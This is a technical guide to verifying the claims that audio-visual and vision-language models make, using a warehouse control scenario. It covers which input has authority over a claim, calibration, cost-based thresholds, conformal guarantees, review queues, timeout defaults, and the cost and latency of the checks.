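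A model may represent a sound internally and still leave it out of its answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, using a language model to score how faithfully its captions described the sound. The score fell from 60% on clips with matching sound and picture to 23% on clips with a swapped soundtrack. The researchers also decoded the model's internal representations of the swapped audio into words, which scored 61.4% for covering the sound events. That is a different measure from the caption score, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the model described the sound better when the researchers blocked information from the picture in its later layers, which supports the view that the picture had suppressed the sound.

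Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*. They traced how much the video and the audio contributed to each word in captions written by nine open models. When the two showed different events, the audio contributed more than the video to words for the event in the soundtrack in most models. The analysis doesn't count sounds that the models left out of their captions.

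Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured the picture's influence by recombining real clips. The invented example below does the same for the question "Is there a reversing alarm in the sound?" Each number is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive number means "yes" is more likely.

| | Sound with an alarm | Sound without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a reversing forklift | 3 | 0 |
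| Picture of an empty aisle | 0 | −3 |

Changing the sound moves the result by 3, and so does changing the picture. The picture's share of the total effect is:

3 / (3 + 3) = 50%

For a question about sound, the picture's share should be zero. Ma and Lin found shares close to 50% in two families of models. They then trained a model on recombined clips, taking the correct answer to each sound question from the soundtrack. On questions held out from training, this lowered the picture's share from 56% to 22%. The proportion of contradictory clips on which the answer followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points.

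The repair helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In one version, answers followed the sound in 60.8% of contradictory clips on the development questions, up from 43.1%. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* also found that training on shifted soundtracks did little to help with muted or swapped ones until the researchers added examples of those to the training.

For a verification layer, it is simpler to send sound claims to a verifier that receives only the sound, though this can also reduce accuracy. Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested did worse on sound questions when the researchers replaced the frames with black ones. Part of that drop is probably because the models could no longer use the shortcut of inferring a sound from its source in the picture. A detector built for audio alone avoids the unfamiliar black frames.

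Claims about timing need both inputs, but the layer can still examine them separately. For "the alarm starts before the forklift moves", a program can compare when the alarm starts in the recording with when the forklift first moves in the frames. Asking a model to judge the timing directly is less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified a shifted soundtrack in only 46.5% of cases. The picture and sound must share a clock, which a builder can test by filming a hand clap.

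### Which input has authority

When inputs disagree, the checking layer needs a rule that doesn't depend on which input a model tends to follow. An input has authority over a claim if it records what the claim describes.

| Claim | Input with authority | What the other inputs can add |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present, or has a certain colour or position | Camera frames | An engine noise can prompt a second look but can't confirm a forklift in view |
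| Somebody says certain words | Recording | Lip movements can help to find the moment; an existing transcript can't confirm the words |
| A sound occurs | Recording | The picture can suggest what to search for |
| A named person is speaking | Recording, compared with a voice sample; frames, if they show the speaker's face | A transcript can suggest a name but can't confirm it |
| A particular object makes a sound | Recording for the sound; frames or separate microphones for its source | A visible object alone doesn't confirm that it makes the sound |
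| A sign has certain words on it | Camera frames | Nothing on the sign proves that its message is true |

The layer should split the output into claims before applying the rule. "The reversing forklift sounds its alarm" contains the claims that the forklift is reversing, that an alarm is sounding and that the alarm comes from the forklift. If the recording has an alarm but the forklift in view is standing still, the alarm may come from another vehicle. The layer can keep "an alarm sounds" and reject the rest.

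The rule also prevents an input from being used to reject something it couldn't have recorded. For example, footage from a camera pointed at belt two is not evidence against a siren behind the camera.

### Why "conflict" should be a separate outcome

Sometimes two inputs both have authority and point to different answers. Calling the claim "unsupported" would be misleading, because one of them does support it. "Cannot tell" is a poor description too if both results are clear. The layer should return "conflict" and attach the evidence from each side. For the claim that Ana is speaking, the outcomes could be:

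| Voice check | Faces in the frame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Ana | Ana's lips match the sound | Supported |
| Matches Ana | Nobody in view is speaking | Supported, with the speaker off screen |
| Too short or noisy | No usable face | Cannot tell |
| Doesn't match Ana | No usable face | Unsupported |
| Matches Ana | Marek's lips match the sound | Conflict |

The layer can delete an unsupported name, but with a conflict it should keep both findings, withhold the name from the control program and pass the case to a person. Frequent conflicts from one camera may also mean that its picture and sound have drifted out of sync, which would be hard to spot if the layer gave conflicts and invented names the same label.

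Two imperfect checks will often disagree by chance. If each gives a wrong yes-or-no answer in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). So the layer should report a conflict only when each result is clear by the standard of its own check, and abstain when either is weak.

A builder can't rely on a model to report conflicts by itself. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a picture, a sound and a sentence that each pointed to a different answer, then asked questions that didn't mention any of the inputs. The researchers had made all three inputs equally trustworthy, so they counted a response as right if it pointed out the conflict or listed all three answers without choosing one.

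Gemini 3 Flash did this in at most 11.6% of cases under any condition. Following the picture was the most common response in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four conditions. Audio usually had the least influence, but spoken statements could have more influence than actual sounds. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed a real sound in 0.9% of cases and a spoken statement in 25.4%. In the warehouse, somebody saying "the alarm is on" might influence such a model more than the alarm itself.

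Asking a model directly whether the picture and sound match may not reveal a mismatch. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, tested an older open model, VideoLLaMA 2. It was right in 51.7% of cases on a matching task, where guessing gives 50%. Three retrained versions scored 49% to 50% on a wider set of yes-or-no questions. The retraining mostly changed how often the model answered "yes". It is safer to check separately what each input contains, then use a program to compare the results.

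### What the rule cannot decide

An input that has authority can still be inaccurate. The camera has authority over the colour of the vest, for example, but yellow lighting can make a white vest look yellow. The layer should therefore check for damage before it applies the rule, though no rule of this kind can detect an input that somebody has convincingly manipulated.

The rule can't settle a conflict between two inputs with equal authority. If the voice matches Ana and the lips match Marek, Ana may be speaking over Marek's radio, the soundtrack may be late, or one of the matches may be wrong. A third source can help by acting as a tie-breaker. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on combinations of text, video, sound and still images. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 65.0% of conflicts in tasks with video and sound, and 85.6% in those that also had a still image, which could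 have served this purpose.

Some of the tasks with an image also included a spoken remark about which evidence to disregard, so the image may not fully explain the better results. Gemini 3 Pro helped create the test, which may have favoured Gemini models. Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2%, compared with 88.6% for people. Across ten models, 86% to 95% of the failures came from following one input and ignoring the others.

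Evidence used to settle a disagreement between inputs has to be independent of those inputs. For example, the radio system's record of which handset was transmitting could show whether Ana was speaking over Marek's radio, but another transcript of the same recording could not.

How to resolve some disagreements depends on what the report is for. Suppose an actor in a dubbed film mouths "wait" in the original language, but the soundtrack has a different word. A subtitling program needs the soundtrack, while a historian studying the original performance may need the lip movements. The builder has to choose whether the layer should check "the actor says" against the soundtrack or the lips.

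The model's report may also match both the recording and the picture but leave unclear what the speaker meant. If Ana says "stop belt two" while pointing at belt ten, a reviewer can confirm her words and her gesture, but not which belt she wanted stopped. The plant could stop both belts and ask her.

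## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to a doubtful claim

Most of the checks described so far produce a score, such as how well a box matches "forklift", how well a sound fits "two" or how close a voice is to Ana's. The layer has to use the score to decide whether to pass or flag the claim, then decide what to do with the claims it flags. Both decisions depend on how serious it would be to pass a false claim or flag a true one.

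### From a score to a probability

A detector's score only ranks boxes, so a score of 0.25 for "forklift" doesn't mean the picture has a 25% chance of containing one. Even scores that look like probabilities can have very different scales from one model to another. In Wang and Lai's self-checks, rejecting the 35% of objects with the lowest probability of "yes" required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

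Calibration converts scores into probabilities that match what happens. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the claims that it gives a 30% probability of being false really are false. To calibrate a detector, a builder collects claims that the generator in use has made about the site's own clips. People label each claim as true or false from the raw input, and a program counts the false claims at each level of the score. The numbers here are invented:

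| Detector's score for "forklift" | Claims | False claims | Probability of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Above 0.40 | 600 | 6 | 1% |

In this warehouse, a claim that scores 0.25 is probably true. The estimates are rough, since with 27 false claims out of 90, the actual share of false claims could be roughly 20% to 40%.

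Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability of being false = 1 / (1 + e^(a × score + b))

A single curve treats every claim with the same score alike. If a score of 0.25 is good evidence for a forklift but poor evidence for a vest, the builder needs a separate curve for each.

The builder should test the calibration on clips not used to fit it. Hsu and colleagues kept all the object mentions from one image in the same part of their data, so that no image appeared in both fitting and testing. For a warehouse, it makes sense to keep whole shifts together, since clips taken a minute apart show nearly the same scene.

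A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed rate. The small verifier in OmniHallu had an error of 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues trained it without a penalty for overconfidence, the error rose to 0.154. Overconfidence is a problem because the panel of larger models doesn't check claims the verifier is confident about. A low calibration error isn't enough, because a verifier that gave every claim in the table above the same 9.5% probability would match the overall rate but couldn't tell a true claim from a false one.

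In *SpanCalib-VLM*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) found that a model that writes out its verdicts tends to be overconfident. They trained a second model to predict what share of human annotators would mark each passage as false. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.37 with the annotators' agreement, compared with 0.29 for the first model (1 would be perfect). Combining the two gave 0.41 on the English data used to tune the system, but only 0.32 on new test data. A similar drop is likely when a checking layer moves from development clips to daily use.

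### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, F the cost of flagging a true claim (a false alarm), and M the cost of passing a false one (a miss). Passing the claim has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The costs in these examples are invented, and only their ratio within each row matters.

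| Claim | Cost of flagging it if true (F) | Cost of passing it if false (M) | Flag if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail in a photo caption | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| A supervisor says "stop belt two" | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| A supervisor says "restart belt two" | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

An invented detail in the caption does three times as much harm as a missing one, so the checking layer removes any detail that is more than 25% likely to be false.

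Rejecting a real stop order is more dangerous than passing a false one, because the belt could keep running with someone's sleeve caught in it, while a false stop only wastes a few minutes of work. The layer should therefore block a stop order only when it is almost certain that nobody gave it. It should pass a restart order only when it is almost certain that somebody did give it, because a wrong restart could injure someone and a delay does little harm.

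A limit of 0.1% is also very hard to verify. A plant would need at least about 3,000 labelled restart claims, none of them false, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Few plants will have that many, so a button press is a better safeguard for restarts than a finely tuned threshold.

If a person is available to review the claim, the layer can also send it to them. Let R be the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer is always right. Passing the claim has the lowest expected cost when p is below R / M, and flagging it without review does when p is above 1 − R / F. For the caption, if R is 0.5, the layer passes details with p below 17%, deletes those above 50% and sends the rest to a person. If R is above 0.75, review is never worthwhile for this caption.

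### Better generators make flags less reliable

Even if a verifier's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, the share of its flagged claims that are actually false depends on how often the generator is wrong. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims from each of two generators. In the first, 28.2% of claims are false, the rate Hsu and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5's object claims. In the second, 6.6% are false, which is within their range for newer models.

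| | 28.2% false | 6.6% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2,820 | 660 |
| False claims flagged | 2,256 | 528 |
| True claims flagged | 718 | 934 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 76% | 36% |
| Share of passed claims that are false | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The second generator's output is much better after the check, but nearly two-thirds of the flags are now wrong, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. To keep 76% of the flags correct, the verifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% with no loss of recall.

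Calibrated probabilities also become out of date when the generator changes. If the scores of true claims and of false claims are each distributed as before, the builder can correct the odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of a false claim / old overall odds)

A claim with a 50% probability of being false under the first generator would have about a 15% probability under the second. But a better generator's remaining errors may be harder to detect, which would also change the scores. Labeling a new sample after each update is safer.

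### Correcting too much

Ren and colleagues measured how the benefit of a check changes with its strength. On yes-or-no questions, SSAV shifts the generator's preference for "yes" by an adjustable amount:

new preference = old preference + strength × (SSAV score − threshold)

They call this calibration, although it doesn't produce probabilities. On one set of difficult questions, a strength of 2 corrected 240 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers and made 109 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 131. The net gain was 127 at strengths 3 and 4, and only 86 at strength 5. The generator also missed more objects that were really there. It correctly answered "yes" for 84.93% of them at strength 2 but only 72.13% at strength 5, because the external evidence was overriding more of its correct answers.

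The suitable strength also depended on the generator. Ren and colleagues used 3 for LLaVA-1.5, 1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 8 for MiniGPT-4, so a builder can't simply copy one model's setting to another.

Wang and Lai's results show the same pattern in captions. Their method, CLOSE, rejects a fixed share of the objects a model mentions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, raising that share from 20% to 35% removed 53 more invented objects but also 142 more real ones. By the cost rule, the extra deletions are worthwhile only if an invented object does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a missing one.

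Rejecting a fixed share of claims is easy to set up because it needs no labelled examples. But it doesn't control how many errors remain, and it removes more mentions of real objects when the generator makes fewer mistakes.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits the errors let through. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to image descriptions. To ensure that at least 90% of descriptions contain no false claim after filtering, the method works as follows:

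1. Split 400 descriptions into claims, label each claim and score how well it matches the image.
2. For each description, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims.
3. Sort the 400 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 361st.
4. Remove every claim in a new description that doesn't score above this threshold.

The new description also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the description comes from the same source as the other 400, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 361st lowest of the 400 is therefore at least 361/401, or just over 90%.

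For LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of descriptions with an error from 87.8% to 10.0%. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because the method then deletes more, and an empty description counts as a success.

*IntroConformal* (September 2026) limits the average share of false claims among those that remain. Its best score comes from asking the generator whether each claim is true. The method adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on n labelled images:

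margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 400 images and a δ of 10%, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold meets a 10% target only if the measured rate is 4.6% or less. The method also tests up to 20,000 thresholds, so one is more likely to pass by luck. The paper's guaranteed limit after correcting for this is 17.0% instead of 10%.

On new images, an average of 5.4% of LLaVA-1.5's remaining claims were false, counting empty descriptions as zero, but 25% of descriptions lost every claim. That figure rose to 57% with a score like the one Li and colleagues used. Many of the deletions were unnecessary, since only 41% of the claims removed from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were false, and only 12% of those removed from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's.

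All these guarantees depend on assumptions that a builder has to check:

- New clips must come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new camera, winter clothing or an update to the generator can break the guarantee, so the builder has to recalibrate.
- The guarantee is an average. The error rate could be far higher on the night shift if most clips come from the day.
- It is only as good as the labels. When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels at random, *IntroConformal* became more cautious and emptied 53.5% of descriptions. If the labeller always accepts a certain kind of false claim, the method may instead choose a threshold that is too lenient.

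*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with equal numbers of true and false claims about objects, in which keeping errors among accepted claims to 5% meant abstaining on 82% of all claims. The paper's method reduces abstentions by scoring enlarged crops of the image when a claim is borderline and keeping the highest score.

A threshold set before a second look at the image is no longer valid afterwards, because extra crops can only raise a claim's score, whether the claim is true or false. When the researchers kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in all 300 trials. Recalibrating on the final scores restored the guarantee. In captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself, where 20.6% of the object claims were false, the method could then accept 34% of claims with an error limit of 10%, compared with 24% without a second look. With a limit of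 5%, it could accept no claims with or without the second look.

Cropping doesn't help much with claims about left and right, so Xu and colleagues also tried mirroring the image. If "the worker is to the left of the forklift" is true, it should become false in the mirror image. Mirroring raised the AUC on such claims from 57% to 77%. Turning the image upside down to test "above" and "below" gave an AUC of 50%, no better than chance, probably because models are trained on few upside-down scenes.

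For the warehouse, a 10% limit on false claims would be acceptable for a daily summary but not for restarting a belt. Such a limit also does not prevent true stop orders from being rejected. The builder should use labelled examples of real stop orders to set a threshold for them that nearly all of them pass.

### What to do with a flagged claim

| Response | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the phrase | Captions with details to spare | The text loses true details |
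| Rewrite it | Errors for which the check found the right answer, such as a misread number | The new wording adds another error |
| Return to the error and regenerate | Long texts from a model that the builder runs | The same error returns in other words |
| Mark it as uncertain | Reports that people read | A program ignores the mark |
| Hold it for a person | Actions that are hard to undo | Delay |

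Deleting a doubtful claim is the simplest option, and a builder can make it more cautious by requiring several checks to agree first. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) removes an object from a caption only if none of three detectors finds it. This helps keep real objects in the caption, but an invented object also stays if any detector makes a false match.

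Rewriting a doubtful claim keeps more information than deleting it, but the new text needs another check because a model wrote it too. *IntroConformal* compared the two approaches on 100 images. Woodpecker, which rewrites answers using detector results, removed 59% of false claims. The paper's own filter removed 97% but also deleted many true claims.

Verifier-Guided Decoding returns to the point of error while the generator is still writing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, introduced it in July 2026. When the generator finishes writing an object's name, a small verifier estimates the risk that the object is absent. It uses the generator's confidence and the attention it pays to the image and to the start of the text. If the risk is above the threshold, the program:

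1. restores the generator's state from just before the name;
2. blocks the name and its synonyms;
3. lets the generator continue from there, which replaces everything after that point.

The researchers set the threshold to accept 90% of the real objects in separate calibration images. On the AMBER test images, the share of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions that were false fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, while the share of objects in the images that the captions covered fell only from 51.0% to 50.8%. A stricter threshold lowered the false share to 2.8% but also reduced coverage to 38.2%.

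The results varied with the model, the images and the quality of the verifier. On Qwen2-VL, the false share fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage also fell from 68.4% to 55.6%. On 4,500 images from another collection, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions naming an object that annotators had confirmed was absent fell only from 8.9% to 7.9%. When the verifier used only the generator's confidence, the false share on AMBER rose to 8.5%, worse than with no correction.

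Blocking a word can also cause the generator to produce a variant of it. Wang and Lai, whose method regenerates text in a similar way, give an example where LLaVA-1.5 was blocked from writing "bowl" and wrote "bowel" instead. They therefore added a table of alternative spellings and related words. In another test, when they checked only objects on a standard list, the number of invented objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210.

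Regeneration suits captions better than control reports. If a report records an order to stop a belt, the program should never substitute more plausible wording. If the layer marks the word "two" as doubtful, it should keep that mark and the recording. Like other probes, the verifier doesn't examine the image again. The program also can't take back text it has already sent, so it has to hold each sentence until the checks finish.

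Marking a doubtful claim preserves this information. A report for human readers can say "belt number unclear" and link to the second of audio in question. If a program will read the output, the mark should be a separate field with a fixed set of values, because a program that searches for "stop belt two" may ignore the word "possibly".

How the program should handle a doubtful claim depends mainly on whether someone can undo the resulting action. Slowing a forklift is easy to reverse, so the program can act at once and lift the speed limit if a later check rejects the claim. Restarting a belt, making an insurance payment or giving a patient a drug may be impossible to reverse, so a doubtful claim should wait for a person or for evidence from another source. Stopping a belt is usually reversible, but stopping some machines halfway through a process can be dangerous, so the plant has to decide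 for each machine whether a doubtful claim should stop it.

### Review by a person

A review works only if the reviewer has time to examine the evidence. In the base-rate example, the better generator still produced 1,462 flags per 10,000 claims. At a minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 24 hours. Nearly two-thirds would be false alarms, and a reviewer who keeps seeing false alarms may start approving claims out of habit.

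Sending doubtful claims to a stronger automatic check first can shorten the queue for human review. OmniHallu's small verifier passed 34.2% of samples to the panel, which raised the average F1 from 78.9 to 80.5. People can then review only the claims that are still doubtful and that an important action depends on.

Reviewers, like automatic verifiers, should examine the raw input before they read the report. The plant can also mix in a few clips with known answers to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

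Reviewers' decisions provide new labels for calibration, but only for claims that the layer flagged. People also need to label a random sample of the claims that the layer passed to estimate how many of them are false.

### When the verifier fails

A verifier can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The layer should record this as "not checked", separately from "cannot tell", because the first calls for repairing the system and the second for finding a clearer recording. A missing result must never count as a pass. If the verifier returns a list of problems, a failed check can leave that list empty, and the program may then treat the claim as approved.

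Each action needs a time limit and a default for when no verdict arrives:

| Waiting action | Default |
|---|---|
| Stop a belt | Stop it |
| Limit a forklift's speed | Apply the limit |
| Restart a belt | Keep it stopped |
| Publish a photo caption | Leave out the unchecked details |

A late verdict can also be dangerous. If approval for a restart arrives two minutes after the order, somebody may have reached into the belt in the meantime. Each verdict should therefore include the time of the clip and expire after a few seconds. Once it has expired, the program should request a new order instead of acting on the old one.

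People can also exploit defaults. If an insurer pays small claims whenever its verifier times out, a fraudster can send very large files to slow it down. Holding unchecked payments removes that incentive. In the warehouse, frequent timeouts would keep stopping the belts, and staff might switch the layer off. The plant needs an alarm for the verifier and ordinary stop buttons that work without it.

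## What the checks cost in time and money

A time limit for the verifier only makes sense if the checks can usually finish within it, and how long they take varies widely. SSAV, which searches for each object four times, adds 16% to captioning time. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single verifier in a text-based agent system can raise the time by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times, mostly because of extra calls to language models.

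### The parts of the bill

| Part | How often it runs | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the output | Once per output | No, because the checks need the list of claims |
| Checking | Once per claim for each verifier | Yes |
| Combining the results | Once per claim or once per output | Only after the checks have finished |
| Regenerating | Only after a claim fails | No, and the new text needs checking too |

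Without regeneration, the totals are:

cost = splitting + (claims × checks per claim × cost per check) + combining

time = splitting + slowest check + combining

The second formula assumes that all the checks run at once. Suppose three models each judge the six warehouse claims, and each of the 18 checks takes two seconds and costs half a cent. Running all 18 takes 36 seconds one after another or two seconds in parallel, and costs $0.09 either way. But running them all in parallel means paying for checks on claims that depend on an object the layer then rejects.

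Checks run in parallel can also slow each other down. *Grounding Probes* (2026) ran two detectors for errors in text at the same time, each on its own graphics card in the same machine. Together they took 33% longer than the slower detector should have needed by itself.

Adding a verifier mainly costs money, but using smaller verifiers can greatly reduce accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' tests on image descriptions, macro F1 rose from 77.6 with one verifier to 80.5 with two and 83.0 with three. When they replaced the large models on the video panel with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score fell by 14 to 16 points.

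Regeneration is practical if the checking layer uses it rarely. *MHSA* (2026) describes a method that screens each answer and corrects only those it flags. On 1,000 questions about objects in images, it corrected 12.3% of the answers, and the average time rose by 43%. Methods that run the generator twice for every answer roughly double the time. Regenerating from the point of error instead of from the beginning saves part of the work.

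### A detector on one graphics card

Ren and colleagues timed SSAV on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. Across 500 images, LLaVA-1.5-7B took an average of 2.355 seconds to describe each image, and checking the objects and editing the text added 0.374 seconds. The descriptions contained 1,569 object claims. The detector searched four times for each claim, making 6,276 calls at about 30 milliseconds each. It reserved 0.67 GB of memory, compared with 14.2 GB for LLaVA, so both fit on the same card.

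Searching once per object would take about a quarter of the checking time, and it still gave more than half of the accuracy gain on the difficult questions described earlier. Ren and colleagues also suggest sharing image features between searches. SSAV's detector encodes the picture and the phrase separately, so a layer could process the picture once and compare it with all four phrases.

The 16% applies only to object claims in fairly long captions. A two-sentence report takes less time to generate but may name as many objects, so the same check would take up a larger share of the total time. Detectors that use the generator's internal states can also be quick. In *EnsemHalDet* (2026), the detection step typically took less than 0.002 seconds, although extracting those states took much longer.

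### What a panel costs

Yang and colleagues estimated the cost of checking one sample, which is a whole description or generated item with about four claims. The last column applies their figures to a hypothetical camera that produces a report every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day.

| Method | Model calls | Time | Cost per sample | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check by GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3 s | $0.02 | $173 |
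| UNIHD (images only) | 4–6 | 12 s | $0.08 | $691 |
| OmniHallu, full system | 5–8 | 15 s | $0.12 | $1,037 |
| OmniHallu with a small verifier first | 1.7–2.8 | 6 s | $0.05 | $432 |

These are rounded averages over different tasks. Five calls would be enough for one split, one call to each of the three panel members and one final verdict, so each model probably judges several claims per call. A system that made a separate call for every claim would cost more.

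The small verifier saves money because the panel sees only the cases it is unsure about. The average time is:

expected time = small verifier's time + share passed on × full check's time

With 34.2% of samples passed on and 15 seconds for the full check, the second part is 5.1 seconds. The estimate of 6 seconds therefore leaves about 0.9 seconds for the small verifier. The design saves time as long as the small verifier takes less time than the panel calls it avoids:

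small verifier's time < (1 − share passed on) × full check's time

By these figures, the average is 6 seconds, but about two-thirds of reports take roughly 1 second and the rest take 16. A program with a 6-second limit would time out on a third of its reports, the ones the small verifier flagged as doubtful.

The estimate also seems to leave out some of the splitting. The small verifier judges individual claims, so a language model has to split every output first. But 1.7 to 2.8 calls is about 34.2% of 5 to 8, which leaves no splitting call for the samples that skip the panel. Counting one for every sample gives 2.4 to 3.4 calls. If splitting takes 3 of the 15 seconds, the average time becomes about 8 seconds:

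3 + 0.9 + 0.342 × 12 = 8.0

A builder also has to measure the share of reports sent to the panel, not only the share of claims. If a verifier is unsure about 34.2% of claims, and its uncertainty about each claim is independent of the others, a report with six claims has a 92% chance of containing at least one that needs the panel.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) provides a measured example of the formula. On a small computer, a fast model screened pictures of cloth and passed 53.4% of them to a slower detector:

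22.67 + 0.534 × 42.47 = 45.4 milliseconds

Each picture took 74.3 milliseconds in total, including 29 for loading it and moving it between programs. Running the slower detector on every picture took 47.8 milliseconds of model time per picture, so screening saved very little time. Most of the drop in total time, from 101.4 to 74.3 milliseconds, came from doing the other work in parallel.

### What the small verifier gives up

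Yang and colleagues tested three ways of using the small verifier:

| Mode | Macro F1 | Samples sent to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier alone | 78.9 | 0% |
| Small verifier first, panel for doubtful cases | 80.5 | 34.2% |
| Panel for everything, with the small verifier weighting its votes | 83.2 | 100% |

These scores aren't comparable with OmniHallu's main results. The full system averages 77.5 over its six tasks, so a direct comparison would make the small verifier look better than the panel it imitates. Yang and colleagues don't name the tasks used to test the three modes. The small verifier started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and video but not sound, so the scores may leave out the audio tasks, where OmniHallu does worst. In the table, running the small verifier first scores 2.6 points lower than the most expensive mode and costs less than half as much.

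The main danger is a false claim that the small verifier confidently accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this type of error on maths problems. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap verifier, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model tested and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. A cheap verifier that works well today may therefore miss a larger share of errors after the generator is upgraded.

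A stronger verifier, GPT-4.1, accepted only about 5% of wrong answers on a harder set of problems. But it rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, and every rejection led to an expensive call. If OmniHallu's small verifier forwarded 46% of samples, the average time in the formula would rise from 6 to 7.8 seconds.

The verifier's records don't show the errors it accepts. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections of its rejected answers. The error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. If the number of panel calls falls, the generator may have improved, or its errors may have become harder to notice.

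### Live control

For a moving machine, a delay can be converted into a distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how far a camera system's detection zone must extend beyond the danger area. Part of that distance is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second multiplied by the response time of the whole system. Its example uses 0.3 seconds. Applied to the checks above, the same speed gives:

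| Delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s, the response time in DGUV's example | 0.5 m |
| 2.7 s, writing and checking a caption with SSAV | 4.4 m |
| 6 s, OmniHallu's average with a small verifier | 9.6 m |
| 15 s, OmniHallu's full system | 24 m |

The generator is too slow here even without a check. A shorter report would take less than 2.4 seconds to write, but probably not less than 0.3 seconds. The forklift's speed limit should therefore rely on a detector that works directly on the camera frames, and equipment certified for the purpose should protect people from the forklift.

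A local detector can be fast enough. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a small computer took 122 to 158 milliseconds to detect, track and count the fruit in each video frame. It handled 30 frames per second because it worked on several frames at once. In the warehouse, a similar system would leave about half of the 0.3 seconds to send the command and slow the forklift. The verification layer can examine the generator's report afterwards.

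### A voice conversation

Suppose a supervisor tells a voice assistant to restart belt two, and the plant wants a reply within two seconds. The relevant checks cover what was said and who said it, and recent systems can do much of this in about a second.

In the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the forced aligner processed a minute of sound in about 0.5 seconds, and the smaller speech recogniser produced the first part of its transcript after 0.09 seconds on average. The aligner returns only the time of each word, so checking whether "two" or "ten" fits the sound better requires a different aligner.

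Speaker checks take longer because they have to wait for more speech. *FASTDIAR* (Torgashov and Köpüklü, 2026) describes a system that labels speakers with a fixed delay of 0.96 seconds. The system runs five times faster than real time on one processor thread, so a faster computer wouldn't remove the delay. *Target Speaker Identification* (Burke, Raj and Kinahan, 2026) reports that labelling speakers and comparing them against one registered voice took about one second in total.

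| Step | Time after the order ends |
|---|---|
| Find the words by forced alignment | 0.5 s |
| Start a second transcript | 0.1 s |
| Check the speaker | 1.0 s |
| All three in parallel | 1.0 s |
| The same, with a third added for interference | 1.3 s |

This leaves 0.7 seconds for finishing the transcript, combining the results and starting the reply. The measurements come from different machines, so the plant would have to time the whole chain on its own equipment, including when it is busy. With 128 requests at once, the recogniser's average wait for the first word rose from 0.09 to 3.2 seconds, and one request in twenty waited more than 6.2 seconds. The recogniser also processed nearly 19 times as much speech per second, which helps with a large archive but doesn't help someone waiting for an answer.

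The short deadline also reduces accuracy. Burke and colleagues tested their system on fairly clean podcast recordings. At the more lenient of two thresholds, it detected a median of 68% of the host's speaking time, and 22% of the audio it labeled as his was somebody else or silence.

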